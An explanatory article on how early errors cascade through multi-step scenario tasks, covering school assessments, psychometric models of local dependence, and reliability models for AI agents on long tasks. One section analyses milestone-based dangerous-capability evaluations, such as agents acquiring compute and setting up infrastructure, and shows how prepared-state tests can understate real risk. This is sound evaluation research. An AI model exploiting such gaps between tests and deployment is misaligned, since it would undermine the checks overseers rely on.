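# Cascading failure, local dependence and rescue points in scenario-based tasks

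## How an early error spreads through a scenario task

A scenario-based task consists of several scored steps that share one unfolding situation. A student might follow a pollution problem from the first water sample to a final report, or a trainee doctor might treat a simulated patient whose condition changes over time. Evaluations of AI agents (language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser) often take the same form, with each action in a long job starting from the files and messages that earlier actions left. This continuity makes the tasks realistic, but it also means that a mistake at the first step can ruin the work at the fourth, or ruin the score there even when the work is good.

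In *Technology-Based Assessment*, Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025) write that scenario tasks in school testing usually have a story that sets a goal, a series of questions that leads towards it, and a final performance that brings the pieces together. One example is a bicycle lane task from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the survey of student achievement that the US Congress requires. Over five items, students run a model that rates a lane's safety from its width and the speed limit, use their findings to design safer roads, and then plan a route that balances safety, cost and length.

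Short, separate questions reveal little about how someone solves a problem. A completely open project can reveal more, but scorers can usually judge only the finished product reliably, and Bennett and colleagues point out that it may give little basis for telling weak students from middling ones. Dividing the project into steps lets scorers see more of the process, but steers everyone down a narrower path than the real problem would. This structure may even improve measurement. Bennett and colleagues cite research that points that way, and suggest that the opening questions help students recall what they know.

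In *Types of Tasks and Items*, the National Assessment Governing Board says it builds NAEP's technology and engineering test mainly from scenarios for the sake of authenticity. A long scenario is meant to take about 25 minutes and yield about 10 to 15 measures of performance. The Board acknowledges that many of these measures are interdependent because they belong to the same scenario, and it adds sets of separate questions to compensate.

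### One mistake, four lost marks

Evidence-centered design is a widely used framework for working out what each step of a test is for. *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) presents it as a way of building an argument. The designer starts with a claim about proficiency, the underlying ability of interest, then asks what behaviour would be evidence for the claim and what task would bring out that behaviour. The scored features of the behaviour, such as whether step 2 was right, are the observables. The paper uses a courtroom example to show how such an argument can fail. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after somebody stole one. That fits her guilt, but a friend may have lent her a different red car that day. Similarly, an earlier error in a scenario-based task is an innocent explanation for a later wrong answer.

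In an invented four-step task, a city will lower the speed limit on a street if cyclists there suffer more than 5 injuries per 10,000 trips. The test-taker has to choose the right data table, compute the injury rate, compare it with the threshold and write a recommendation. The folder holds tables for two different years. The current table lists 18 injuries in 30,000 trips, a rate of 6, so the limit should come down. One test-taker opens the older table by mistake and finds 12 injuries in 40,000 trips. She correctly computes a rate of 3 from that table, notes that it is below 5, and writes a clear, well-argued recommendation to leave the speed limit alone.

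She scores zero out of four against the answer key, although she made only one mistake. That mistake is a carried error, meaning an error at one step that changes performance, or the score, at a later step. When each failure in a chain follows from a carried error, the chain is a cascade. Her cascade is only in the scores, because her arithmetic and reasoning were correct.

### What the later steps inherit

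A step's inherited state is everything it starts from: files, data, earlier answers and, for an AI agent, the conversation so far. An early error spreads by changing that state, and how to interpret a later step's score depends on how the error changed it.

Sometimes the error blocks the next step. If the older table had no column for trips, there would be no rate to compute, and the zeros at steps 2 to 4 would give no direct information about arithmetic or writing, because neither skill was observed. The same happens when an agent fails to install a program that every later command needs.

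The test-taker above, by contrast, could do every step but worked from the wrong table. A scorer can still assess her arithmetic by checking her rate against the table she used, provided the record shows which one it was.

An early choice can also make a later step easier or harder. If the older table already listed injuries per 10,000 trips, step 2 would only require copying a number, and a mark there would mean much less. If the table instead gave injuries by month and trips by year, the computation would be harder than the designer intended. Levy (2012), in *Psychometric Advances, Opportunities, and Challenges for Simulation-Based Assessment*, discusses a similar case in a computer network simulator, where the way a student sets a password on one device can affect what else needs doing.

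An early error can also lower marks on later steps by using up time, even if it is corrected. Suppose the test-taker notices her mistake after ten minutes and goes back to repair it. Steps 1 to 3 are now right, but she has only a few minutes left for the recommendation, so it is underdeveloped. A scorer who sees only the answers will conclude that she handles data well and writes badly. Agents face the same problem when an evaluation limits their running time or number of actions.

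An early error can spread as a mistaken idea as well as through a file or a number. Bennett and colleagues note that test-takers who draw a wrong conclusion early may carry it forward, particularly where later items build on earlier results, as in the bicycle-lane task.

A carried error can leave the later score unchanged. If the old table had given a rate of 7, she would have answered "above the threshold" and recommended a lower limit, matching the key at steps 3 and 4 by luck. Step 3 has only two possible answers, so a wrong rate will quite often fall on the correct side of the threshold.

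### Dependence with and without a carried error

Standard methods for analysing tests assume local independence, which means that among people of equal proficiency, knowing who got step 1 right doesn't help predict who gets step 2 right. Levy's version of this idea is that once a scorer has used an answer to update a belief about proficiency, that answer has no further influence on what the other answers mean. Local dependence is any relation between observables that remains among people of equal proficiency.

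The speed-limit task violates the assumption. Among equally able people, nearly all who open the old table will get step 2 wrong according to the answer key, and most who open the current one will get it right.

The same four answers can favour either low or high proficiency, depending on how the scorer treats the links between the steps. In one of Levy's illustrations, a high-proficiency student answers a question correctly with probability 0.9 and a low-proficiency student with probability 0.2. The low-proficiency student is therefore eight times as likely to answer wrongly (0.8 against 0.1). Applying these figures to all four steps of the speed-limit task is a simplification, since it assumes a single proficiency behind all of them. A scorer who treats the four wrong answers as independent multiplies four factors of 8 and finds that the evidence favours low proficiency by 4,096 to 1. If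 the scorer counts only the choice of table, the evidence favours low proficiency by 8 to 1. If the scorer instead marks steps 2 to 4 against the table the student used, each of those three answers is right and favours high proficiency by 4.5 to 1, so the whole performance favours high proficiency by about 11 to 1.

Carried errors are only one source of local dependence. A person who cycles to work may find every step of the speed-limit task a little easier than an equally able person who has never ridden a bicycle, because the cyclist already has a feel for what makes a street dangerous. Bennett and colleagues describe this as an interaction between task and person. They argue that a test made of short questions can even it out by varying the topics, but that long scenarios leave room for only a few. Reading tests have a related problem when several questions are about one passage and something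 about the passage, unrelated to reading skill, affects all the answers. Levy warns that ignoring this kind of dependence can make a test look more precise than it is.

In these cases, a shared cause affects both steps, and step 1 has no effect on step 2. Bennett and colleagues describe three science items from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, that are close to a pure example. The items share an opening text about a fish farm, but none builds on another. The bicycle-lane task, by contrast, has both a shared topic and results that later steps use.

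One way to tell the two kinds of dependence apart is to imagine that the test gave everyone the current table just before step 2. Nobody's rate would then depend on which table they had picked, so step 2 would no longer depend on step 1 through the data. The cyclist would still have the same advantage. The first kind of dependence is directed, meaning that changing the earlier step changes the later one, whereas changing step 1 does not affect dependence that comes from a shared cause.

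With real scores, it is harder to tell why answers are related. Bao and Mislevy, in *Assessing Local Item Dependence in Building Explanation Tasks*, studied science questions in which students first make a claim and then explain the evidence for it. Solving one part may raise the chance of solving the next. But the explanation also requires a skill in scientific inquiry that the claim does not, and a leftover relation between answers may reflect an ability that the statistical model omitted. They also note that a model with enough separate abilities can always restore local independence. The analyst therefore cannot choose between the two accounts from the mathematics alone and has to know what the questions require.

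A carelessly worded question can also make an earlier step depend on a later one. If step 3 reads "Compare the current year's rate with the threshold", it gives away the answer to step 1, and any test-taker who is free to turn back can correct a wrong choice of table. This help comes from the wording of the test, not from a carried error, and is available to everyone who reads carefully, but it still inflates scores on step 1.

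### Changing the task or changing the score

A test designer who worries about cascades can intervene while the test-taker is working or adjust only the scoring.

A reset returns the task to an earlier or standard state, whether or not it supplies a correct result. For example, the test might clear the test-taker's worksheet and send her back to the folder, where she may well open the old table again. A rescue point is a place where the test supplies a correct intermediate state, so that a failed step does not spoil the next one. For instance, the current table might load for everybody after step 1. Usage varies. Bennett and colleagues use "leveling" for giving a correct starting value for a new item. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP 2026 Reading Specifications* use "resetting" for supplying the correct response to a question the student has already answered, such as by replacing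 poor notes so that they do not affect the score on the next item. Both practices are rescue points as defined here.

A scoring checkpoint is an intermediate result that earns partial credit, such as one mark for opening the current table and another for a rate of 6. It doesn't change the task. A saved state is a stored copy of an environment and its history, from which a run can resume. It is mainly used to test software agents, since a person taking an exam can't be returned to an earlier state. Saving the state doesn't affect the run. Loading it is a reset, which can also serve as a rescue if the stored work is correct.

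The practical difference shows up after the test is over. A scorer can add or drop scoring checkpoints a year later and recompute every result from the same logs, as long as the logs recorded the intermediate work. Nobody can add a rescue point to a finished run, because from that moment on the test-taker would have been looking at a different table and doing different things. (Announcing the partial credit beforehand might shift where people spend their effort, but it would not repair anything in the state they inherit.)

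With a rescue point, the score at step 2 reflects whether she can compute a rate from the right table once she has it, rather than whether she reaches the right rate by her own route. She may also learn that her first choice was wrong, and she loses the chance to discover that for herself. Bennett and colleagues call leveling controversial partly because it does not let test-takers follow their own path. They also question whether it works, since people remember their earlier reasoning. A test-taker persuaded by the old figures that the street is safe may keep arguing for the present speed limit even with the new table in front of her.

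Independence is not always worth restoring, either, because the answers to two related questions can be more informative together than as separate marks. Levy discusses a pair of physics questions about head-on collisions. In the first, a car and a truck have the same weight and speed, and the student must say which exerts the greater force on the other (neither does). In the second, the truck weighs twice as much and travels half as fast, and the forces are still equal. A student who gets the first right and then says that the truck exerts more force probably believes that heavier objects push harder. The same wrong answer from a student who also missed the first question might not support that conclusion.

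Whether to rescue the test-taker in the speed-limit task depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that she can compute a rate, her zero at step 2 is no evidence against it, and a rescue point would have produced a cleaner observation. If the claim is that she can go from a folder of files to a sound recommendation unaided, picking the wrong table and never noticing is the failure that matters. That claim requires end-to-end success, which means completing the whole task without rescue.

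Now suppose a second test-taker makes the same slip, realises at step 3 that the table predates a new road layout, goes back for the current one and finishes correctly. She has recovered, meaning that she noticed and repaired her own earlier error and then completed the task. A rescue point after step 1 would have removed the error before she could find it. The two cases raise two questions that need evidence. When is a failure at a later step evidence about the skill that step was supposed to measure? And when is recovery part of the proficiency itself, so that a test that prevents it measures something else?

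## Probability models of compounding errors and resets

A probability model of a scenario-based task uses assumptions about the steps, such as how often each one fails and whether a failure is reversible, to calculate the chance of finishing the whole task. The calculation is exact, so it shows how much each assumption matters, but it can't show whether the assumptions are true of a particular test-taker or AI agent. This is a serious limit because the result depends heavily on them. An agent that goes wrong on 5% of steps may have a 36%, 80% or 95% chance of ending a 20-step task successfully, depending on whether it can repair its errors and whether they happen separately or all at once. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long agent tasks, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks as an open problem.

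### When every step has to succeed

The lowest of those three figures comes from the simplest model. An agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, and one error fails the task. Of the 95% of runs that survive step 1, 95% survive step 2, so 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, survive both. After 20 steps the figure is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Under this product rule, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting a single step right.

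In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) assume that step accuracy, p, is constant and independent throughout the task and that the agent never corrects itself. Under these assumptions, the probability of completing the task drops below a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. It falls below one half at step 14 when p is 0.95, at step 69 when p is 0.99, and at step 693 when p is 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer, although step accuracy improves by less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can for this reason make progress look slower than it is. They offer the formula as an illustration, since their own experiments found that step accuracy does not stay constant.

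Whether or not the steps are independent, the chance of passing all of them equals the chance of passing step 1, times the chance of passing step 2 among runs that passed step 1, and so on. Independence matters when an evaluator takes those factors from another source, as in a milestone estimate, which multiplies success rates measured from prepared states.

If 60% of test-takers in the speed-limit task from the previous section pick the right table, and 90% of all test-takers can compute the injury rate when they have that table, multiplying the two gives 54%. But if the people who pick the right table are also better at arithmetic, and 95% of them compute the rate correctly, then 57% complete both steps. The first estimate is too low because the 90% is accurate for all test-takers, while the calculation needs the rate among those who picked the right table.

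When a single error fails the whole run, its effect on later steps makes no difference to end-to-end success. An error carried into later steps can still change the partial score, as it did in the speed-limit task.

### A constant failure rate

Long jobs rarely come in natural steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the time a person would need for them, and assumed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of that time, however far it has come. If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

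S(t) = e^(−λt).

The agent's half-life, h = ln(2)/λ, is the task length at which its chance of success is one half, and the same curve can be written as S(t) = 2^(−t/h). This is the product rule with arbitrarily small steps. Cutting an hour-long task into six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces and multiplying their success rates gives the same answer. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

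The model also fixes how quickly the feasible length shrinks when a user demands more reliability. The length passed 80% of the time solves 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, so

t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

The ratio does not depend on the failure rate, so it is the same for a weak agent and a strong one. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time and 9-minute tasks 90% of the time. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks under a minute long.

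Evaluators can check this prediction. If the measured ratio is far from 0.32, a single constant failure rate can't describe the whole set of tasks. The research organisation METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, but the model predicts they would be only about three times shorter. A ratio close to 0.32 would not prove the model right, since other curves can pass through the same two points.

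### When the agent can repair an error

Suppose now that errors are no longer fatal. At each step, an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.05, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 0.2. If P is the chance of being on track now, the chance after one more step is

0.95 × P + 0.2 × (1 − P).

Starting from P = 1, this gives 0.95 after one step and 0.91 after two. The decline slows as P approaches 0.2/(0.05 + 0.2) = 0.8, where errors and repairs balance. After t steps, P is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75ᵗ, which is within a tenth of a percentage point of 0.8 by step 20.

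| Steps | No repair | Repair with probability 0.2 | Same, but one error in five is silent and permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The agent in the middle column makes errors as often as the one that can't repair them. Only 36% of its 20-step runs are free of errors. Another 44% contain at least one error but end on track, so more than half of its successes involve recovery. A check of the final product would pass these recovered runs, but a score that requires every step to be right the first time would not.

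*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same equation to model a language model that revises its answer to one question over several rounds. The two probabilities can reasonably stay constant in that setting because only the latest answer goes into the next round. An agent in the middle of a long task works from its whole history, and an error from fifteen steps ago may be much harder to undo than one from the last step, since later work depends on it. The chain still gives every error the same 0.2 chance of repair, whatever its age.

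It also treats all errors alike. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates syntax errors, which the software running the agent's commands catches, from errors of meaning, which it runs without flagging, and gives each kind its own repair rate. The last column of the table applies this structure to the present example, assuming that one error in five is an error of meaning and that the agent never repairs those. This lowers success after 20 steps only from 0.80 to 0.70, but success no longer has a floor and falls to 0.36 by step 100. On long tasks, a small share of unnoticed errors can matter more than the overall error rate.

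Extra detail of this kind makes a model harder to estimate from data. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* also includes a parameter for how much an uncorrected error harms later steps. Severe harm with quick repair can look much like mild harm with slow repair in the data, so the analysis checks whether the estimates of harm and repair are correlated.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a way to test another assumption, that what an agent does next depends only on its current state. The method sorts logged steps into states, fits a chain that ends in either success or failure, and tests whether a chain that also remembers the previous state fits better. If it does, the simpler chain's predictions are not supported. The validation used controlled sets of runs, and applying the method to raw logs from two well-known agent benchmarks remains future work.

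### Steps that share a cause

The product rule also fails when one thing decides the outcome of several steps. Suppose two steps need the same piece of software, which works in a fraction r of runs. Both steps succeed when it works and fail when it doesn't. Each step has a success rate of r, and the chance that both succeed is also r, but the product rule gives r². If r is 0.1, the true probability is ten times the estimate. If 20 steps with a success rate of 0.95 all depend on a single cause like this, the chance of passing them all is 0.95.

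Dependence can also make the end-to-end success rate lower than it would be if the steps were independent. If every run fails at exactly one of the 20 steps, and each step is equally likely to be the one, then each step succeeds 95% of the time but no run succeeds. A milder form could arise when steps share a fixed amount of time, so that spending more on one leaves less for the next. Separate success rates of 95% are therefore compatible with any end-to-end success rate from 0 to 95%.

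Task difficulty is a common cause of step outcomes in nearly every evaluation. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy, with a success rate of 0.99 per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.91. The average rate is 0.95. After 20 steps, 82% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones survive, or 48% overall, while applying the product rule to the average rate gives 36%. The gap widens with length, and by step 60 the true survival rate is about six times the product.

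In this example, the failure rate also appears to fall as the work goes on, although it stays constant within each task. At the first step, 5% of runs fail. At step 21, only about 2% of the surviving runs fail, because most of them are on easy tasks.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his half-life paper. He withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents' failure rates fall during a task. He also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

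Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve behind such conclusions, which plots success against the time each task takes a human, can't determine how the failure rate changes during a task. Unless the curve METR fits is especially steep, it can arise from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. It can also arise from tasks in which the failure rate rises throughout. More tasks would make the curve more precise but wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

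The agreement between two runs of the same task shows how much tasks differ in difficulty, and therefore how much of the apparent fall in the failure rate could come from those differences. In the example above, 48% of single runs survive 20 steps. If all the tasks were equally hard, both runs of a task would survive 0.48², or about 23%, of the time. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, both survive about 35% of the time, because an agent that gets through a task once is probably on an easy one.

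This inference assumes that two runs don't agree because of a shared problem, such as a server fault that spoiled both. Zhao also has to assume that a ten-minute task is like the first ten minutes of an hour-long one, and no one can test that with data in which each task has only one length. He suggests experiments on the same task at several lengths.

### Repeated attempts and what a failure erases

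In all these models, the agent gets one run at the task. An agent that can keep trying is more likely to succeed, and how much more likely depends on what it loses when it fails.

This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether an agent could acquire computing resources and set up its own infrastructure. Complete successes are rare, so Phuong and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that divides the task into ordered milestones. Evaluators place the agent in a prepared state at the start of each milestone and run it several times. Each prepared state is a rescue point because it gives the agent a correct starting position whether or not the agent could have reached one itself. In the October 2026 preprint *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues ask what follows when every one of these runs fails, a record they call a clean sheet.

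Their model is a chain of milestones that the agent must pass in order, with a limited number of attempts, each of which is one try at one milestone. A success moves the agent to the next milestone. Under full reset, any failure sends it back to the beginning. Under full retention, it retries the failed milestone, as if its state were saved after each success. Intermediate rules save the state after only some of the milestones.

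Suppose an agent has 20 attempts to pass four milestones, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. A single uninterrupted pass through all four succeeds with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Under full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row. That run can end at any attempt from the 4th to the 20th, which gives 17 possible positions, each with probability 0.0001. The probability that at least one of them occurs is at most their sum, 0.0017. Under full retention, the four successes can fall anywhere among the 20 attempts. There are 4,845 ways to place them, so the same method gives an upper bound of about 0.48.

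| Where a failure sends the agent | Patterns counted | Upper bound | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the start (full reset) | 17 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 |
| Back to the start, or to a saved state after milestone 2 | 153 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Nowhere; it retries the same milestone (full retention) | 4,845 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The bound for full retention is loose because the sum counts some outcomes more than once. A series of attempts with five successes, for example, contains five different sets of four, so it is counted five times. The exact value is the chance of at least four successes in 20 independent attempts, about 0.13. That is nearly 90 times the chance under full reset, for an agent with the same ability at every milestone.

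The gap between full retention and full reset also grows with the number of attempts. Let p be the success probability at each milestone, B the number of attempts and k the number of milestones. As long as success remains rare, the chance of finishing is roughly Bpᵏ under full reset and (Bp)ᵏ/k! under full retention. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the chance of finishing under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

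### How far ten failures go

An evaluator doesn't know the success probabilities and has only the record of failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyze a record from the 2024 study, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1 in 100. Their procedure wrongly rules out a chance above 1 in 100 at most 2.5% of the time.

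The calculation excludes every combination of success probabilities that would make 40 straight failures less than 2.5% likely. Among the remaining combinations, an uninterrupted pass is most likely when all four milestones have the same success probability, about 0.088, which gives a chance of 0.088⁴, or roughly 0.00006. Under full reset, an uninterrupted pass can start at B − 3 positions in a budget of B attempts. The sum of the chances over these positions stays under 0.01 for up to 166 positions, so the bound covers up to 169 attempts.

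A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. The simple count is slightly pessimistic because a winning run can begin only when the agent is at the start, and some attempts are used on passes that get beyond the first milestone before failing. At 186 attempts, the equal-probability case exceeds 1 in 100, so this method cannot extend the result further.

Under full retention, the same 40 failures support the bound for only 10 attempts. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about what the agent loses when it fails. This loss depends on the environment where the agent will operate, and the test record does not contain it.

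The reset rule also determines how much testing a stronger claim would need. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a budget of a million attempts over four milestones, with a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000. About 1,200 failures would be enough under full reset, but full retention would require about 16 million, which makes the method impractical. Any real environment where an agent can save its work will be closer to full retention, the case that needs more testing.

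### From prepared states to real use

These bounds carry over to deployment only under three conditions that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set out. The agent must pass the milestones in order, with no shortcuts or alternative routes, and every attempt must use up part of the budget. Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must also never be higher than its chance from the prepared state in the test. They call this link between test and deployment the transport assumption, and they state that the test does not check it.

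The assumption allows attempts to depend on each other. The agent may remember earlier attempts, change its approach or take advice from a user, as long as none of this raises its chance of success above the tested rate. There is reason to expect the assumption to hold in many cases, because a prepared state is correct and tidy, while a state the agent reached by itself may contain hidden errors that make the next milestone harder.

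An agent that built its own working state may know where everything is, whereas one given a prepared state has to work with somebody else's files. An agent may also learn from its failures, so that its fiftieth attempt is much better than its first. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found that milestone estimates can understate end-to-end success.

A shared cause can break the assumption even when every measured rate is accurate. The preprint's counterexample has two milestones, two attempts and full retention. A hidden condition, fixed for the whole series of attempts, holds with probability r. If it holds, every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. Tests from freshly prepared states correctly find a success rate of r at each milestone, so the model predicts completion with probability r². The true probability is r, because an agent can pass the first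 milestone only if the condition holds, and it is then certain to pass the second. When r is 0.1, the model's supposed upper limit is 1%, but the actual risk is 10%.

To find this problem, an evaluator has to let the agent continue from a state it reached on its own and check whether it does better there than the prepared-state tests predicted. More runs from prepared states would only measure r more precisely.

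## Statistical models of dependence between steps

A test analyst usually starts from a table of scores, with a row for each person and a column for each step. Statistical models can estimate how strongly the steps are related among people of equal proficiency and adjust the results for that relation. They are much less useful for explaining why the steps are related, because an error carried from one step to the next and a shared cause can produce the same table.

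### Local independence in numbers

Let Xᵢ be 1 if a person gets step i right and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for proficiency. Local independence means that, at any given θ, the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ | θ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | θ) × … × P(Xₙ = xₙ | θ).

In *On the Modeling of Local Dependence*, Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026) call this the strong form. Analysts often settle for a weaker form, which requires only that no two steps are correlated once θ is fixed.

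Suppose a group of people with the same proficiency take the first two steps of the speed-limit task. Each chooses the right table with probability 0.6. Those who chose the right table reach the right injury rate with probability 0.8, and those who chose the wrong one do so with probability 0.2, perhaps by finding the current figures elsewhere in the folder. Overall, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, get step 2 right. If the steps were independent, 0.6 × 0.56, or 33.6%, would get both right, but the actual share is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%.

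| Result | If the steps were independent | With the carried error |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.336 | 0.48 |
| Only step 1 right | 0.264 | 0.12 |
| Only step 2 right | 0.224 | 0.08 |
| Both wrong | 0.176 | 0.32 |

The two-step score averages 1.16 in both columns, but its variance is higher under dependence. The two steps have variances of 0.240 and 0.246, so the score has a variance of 0.486 if they are independent. Dependence adds twice the covariance, 2 × (0.48 − 0.336) = 0.288, and raises the total to 0.774. Since everyone in the group is equally proficient, the added variance is all noise. An analyst who assumes independence will underestimate the noise variance by more than a third.

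### Trait dependence and response dependence

Marais and Andrich (2008), in *Formalizing Dimension and Response Violations of Local Independence in the Unidimensional Rasch Model*, separated two ways in which local independence can fail. The Rasch model is the simplest member of item response theory, the standard family of models that relate answers to proficiency. It gives each question a difficulty b and sets the chance of a right answer at

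P(Xᵢ = 1 | θ) = e^(θ − bᵢ) / (1 + e^(θ − bᵢ)).

A person whose proficiency equals the difficulty has an even chance.

Under trait dependence, each group of questions draws on an extra ability of its own, such as the cyclist's feel for dangerous streets. *The effectiveness of weighted least squares means and variance adjusted based fit indices* (Han, 2022) gives the equations. In scenario s, the model replaces θ with θ + cθ′ₛ, where θ′ₛ is the scenario's own trait, unrelated to θ, and c is its weight. The abilities that two scenarios measure then correlate at 1/(1 + c²), which is 0.5 when c is 1 and 0.2 when c is 2.

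Response dependence is the statistical counterpart of a carried error. A right answer to one question lowers the difficulty of a later question from b to b − d, and a wrong answer raises it to b + d. The two-step example fits this model exactly if the group's proficiency equals the difficulty of step 2 and d is ln 4, or about 1.39. The odds of success at step 2 are then 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.8) after a success at step 1 and 1 to 4 (0.2) after a failure. Andrich and Kreiner show how to estimate this shift from data in *Quantifying Response Dependence Between Two Dichotomous Items Using the Rasch Model*, and argue that a change in difficulty is easier to interpret than other measures of dependence.

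But a shared cause could also have produced the results in the example. Suppose half the group know traffic data well. They always choose the right table, and they get the rate right 92% of the time. The other half succeed at each step 20% of the time, and within each half the two steps are independent. The share who get both right is 0.5 × 1 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the shares for the other three combinations of right and wrong also match the example. Testing more people on these two steps would therefore not show which account is true.

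A third account, called surface dependence, also fits. It assumes that people sometimes answer two similar questions as if they were one. If the result of step 2 copies that of step 1 with probability 0.6 and is otherwise equally likely to be success or failure, the probability of success on step 2 is again 0.8 after a success on step 1 and 0.2 after a failure. Noventa and colleagues complain that the field has many overlapping names for such mechanisms, and that writers often use "local dependence" for all of them.

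### Detecting leftover relations

A common check, Yen's Q3, starts by fitting a model that assumes independence. For each person and question, the analyst subtracts the predicted chance of success from the actual score of 0 or 1. Q3 is the correlation between these residuals for two questions. If the predictions were the true probabilities, Q3 would be 0.59 in the two-step example and zero for independent steps. In practice the analyst has to estimate proficiency from the same answers, so the accuracy of Q3 depends on that estimate.

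The Mantel-Haenszel test avoids the estimate by sorting people into groups with the same score on the rest of the test. In each group, the expected number who get both questions right is the number right on one times the number right on the other, divided by the group's size. The test adds up the observed numbers O, the expected numbers E and the variances V over all groups, and computes

(ΣO − ΣE)² / ΣV.

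For one group of 100 people who follow the example exactly, O is 48, E is 33.6 and V is about 5.97, so the statistic is about 35. If the questions were independent, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. If the "rest of the test" that the analyst uses to sort people includes steps 3 and 4, which may carry the same error, the grouping can hide some of the dependence. Sorting by scores from other scenarios would be safer.

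In *Detecting local item dependence stemming from minor dimensions*, Balázs and De Boeck compared these methods on simulated data with few people and few questions. A modified Mantel-Haenszel test was best at deciding whether a given pair of questions was dependent. Q3 and a standardized comparison of odds were best at ranking pairs by how dependent they were. The simulations covered only dependence caused by extra traits, so they do not show which method best detects carried errors.

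Checks on a model's overall fit can miss carried errors almost completely. Han simulated tests of 30 and 60 questions, taken by 250 to 1,000 people, and ran each condition a thousand times. With trait dependence, three common fit indices got worse as the errors in estimated ability grew, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.95 in absolute value. With response dependence, those correlations were only about 0.25. Two of the indices showed a perfect fit in every condition but one, even where a right answer to the first question in a set multiplied the odds on later ones by more than 50. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because the first question in each set was also the hardest. Most simulated people probably got it wrong and were penalized equally on the later questions, so there was less variation to detect.

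Pairwise tests can detect only violations of the weak form of local independence, as *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) points out. For example, sign errors at steps 1 and 2 of a calculation might cancel out, so that step 3 is right after two errors or none and wrong after one. If each error independently has a 50% chance of happening, no two of the three steps are correlated, but the results of any two determine the third.

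### Models that allow for dependence

The simplest remedy is to add up the steps and treat the scenario as one question with several possible scores. The partial credit model does this for a scenario with scores from 0 to m. It sets the odds of scoring k rather than k − 1 at

P(k | θ) / P(k − 1 | θ) = e^(θ − δₖ),

where δₖ is the threshold for the k-th point. *Accounting for Local Dependence with the Rasch Model* shows that these thresholds absorb the dependence between the steps. In the two-step example, the scores 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.32, 0.20 and 0.48. The odds of scoring 1 rather than 0 are 0.6 to 1, and those of scoring 2 rather than 1 are 2.4 to 1, so the second point is easier to get than the first. That never happens with two independent steps, because middling scores are then too common.

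A single combined score doesn't distinguish test takers who earned one point by choosing the right table but miscalculating from those who chose the wrong table and somehow reached the right rate. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* describes this as a loss of both statistical and diagnostic information. Long simulations lose the most. Levy notes that some computer-network tasks take students a few hours, and considers a single observable too little to get from that much work.

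A testlet model keeps the separate scores. A testlet is a group of questions that share material, such as a reading passage, and Bradlow, Wainer and Wang proposed the model in 1999. In the version that Noventa and colleagues give, the chance of success on question i in scenario t is

P(Xᵢ = 1 | θ, uₜ) = e^(θ − bᵢ − uₜ) / (1 + e^(θ − bᵢ − uₜ)).

Each person has a separate u for each scenario, which makes all of that scenario's steps harder or easier for that person by the same amount. This is a form of trait dependence. Given θ and u, the model treats the steps as independent.

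Step models suit tasks in which an early failure blocks the rest. Let Fᵢ be the chance of passing step i among people of a given proficiency who have reached it. Someone who fails step 1 contributes only 1 − F₁ to the likelihood, and someone who passes step 1 but fails step 2 contributes F₁ × (1 − F₂). The model therefore doesn't count an unreached step as a wrong answer, and the difficulty of step 2 describes only the people who reached it. Proficiency must still capture everything that helps people pass both steps. Otherwise, step 2 will look easier than it would be for everyone, because the people who reach it are a select group.

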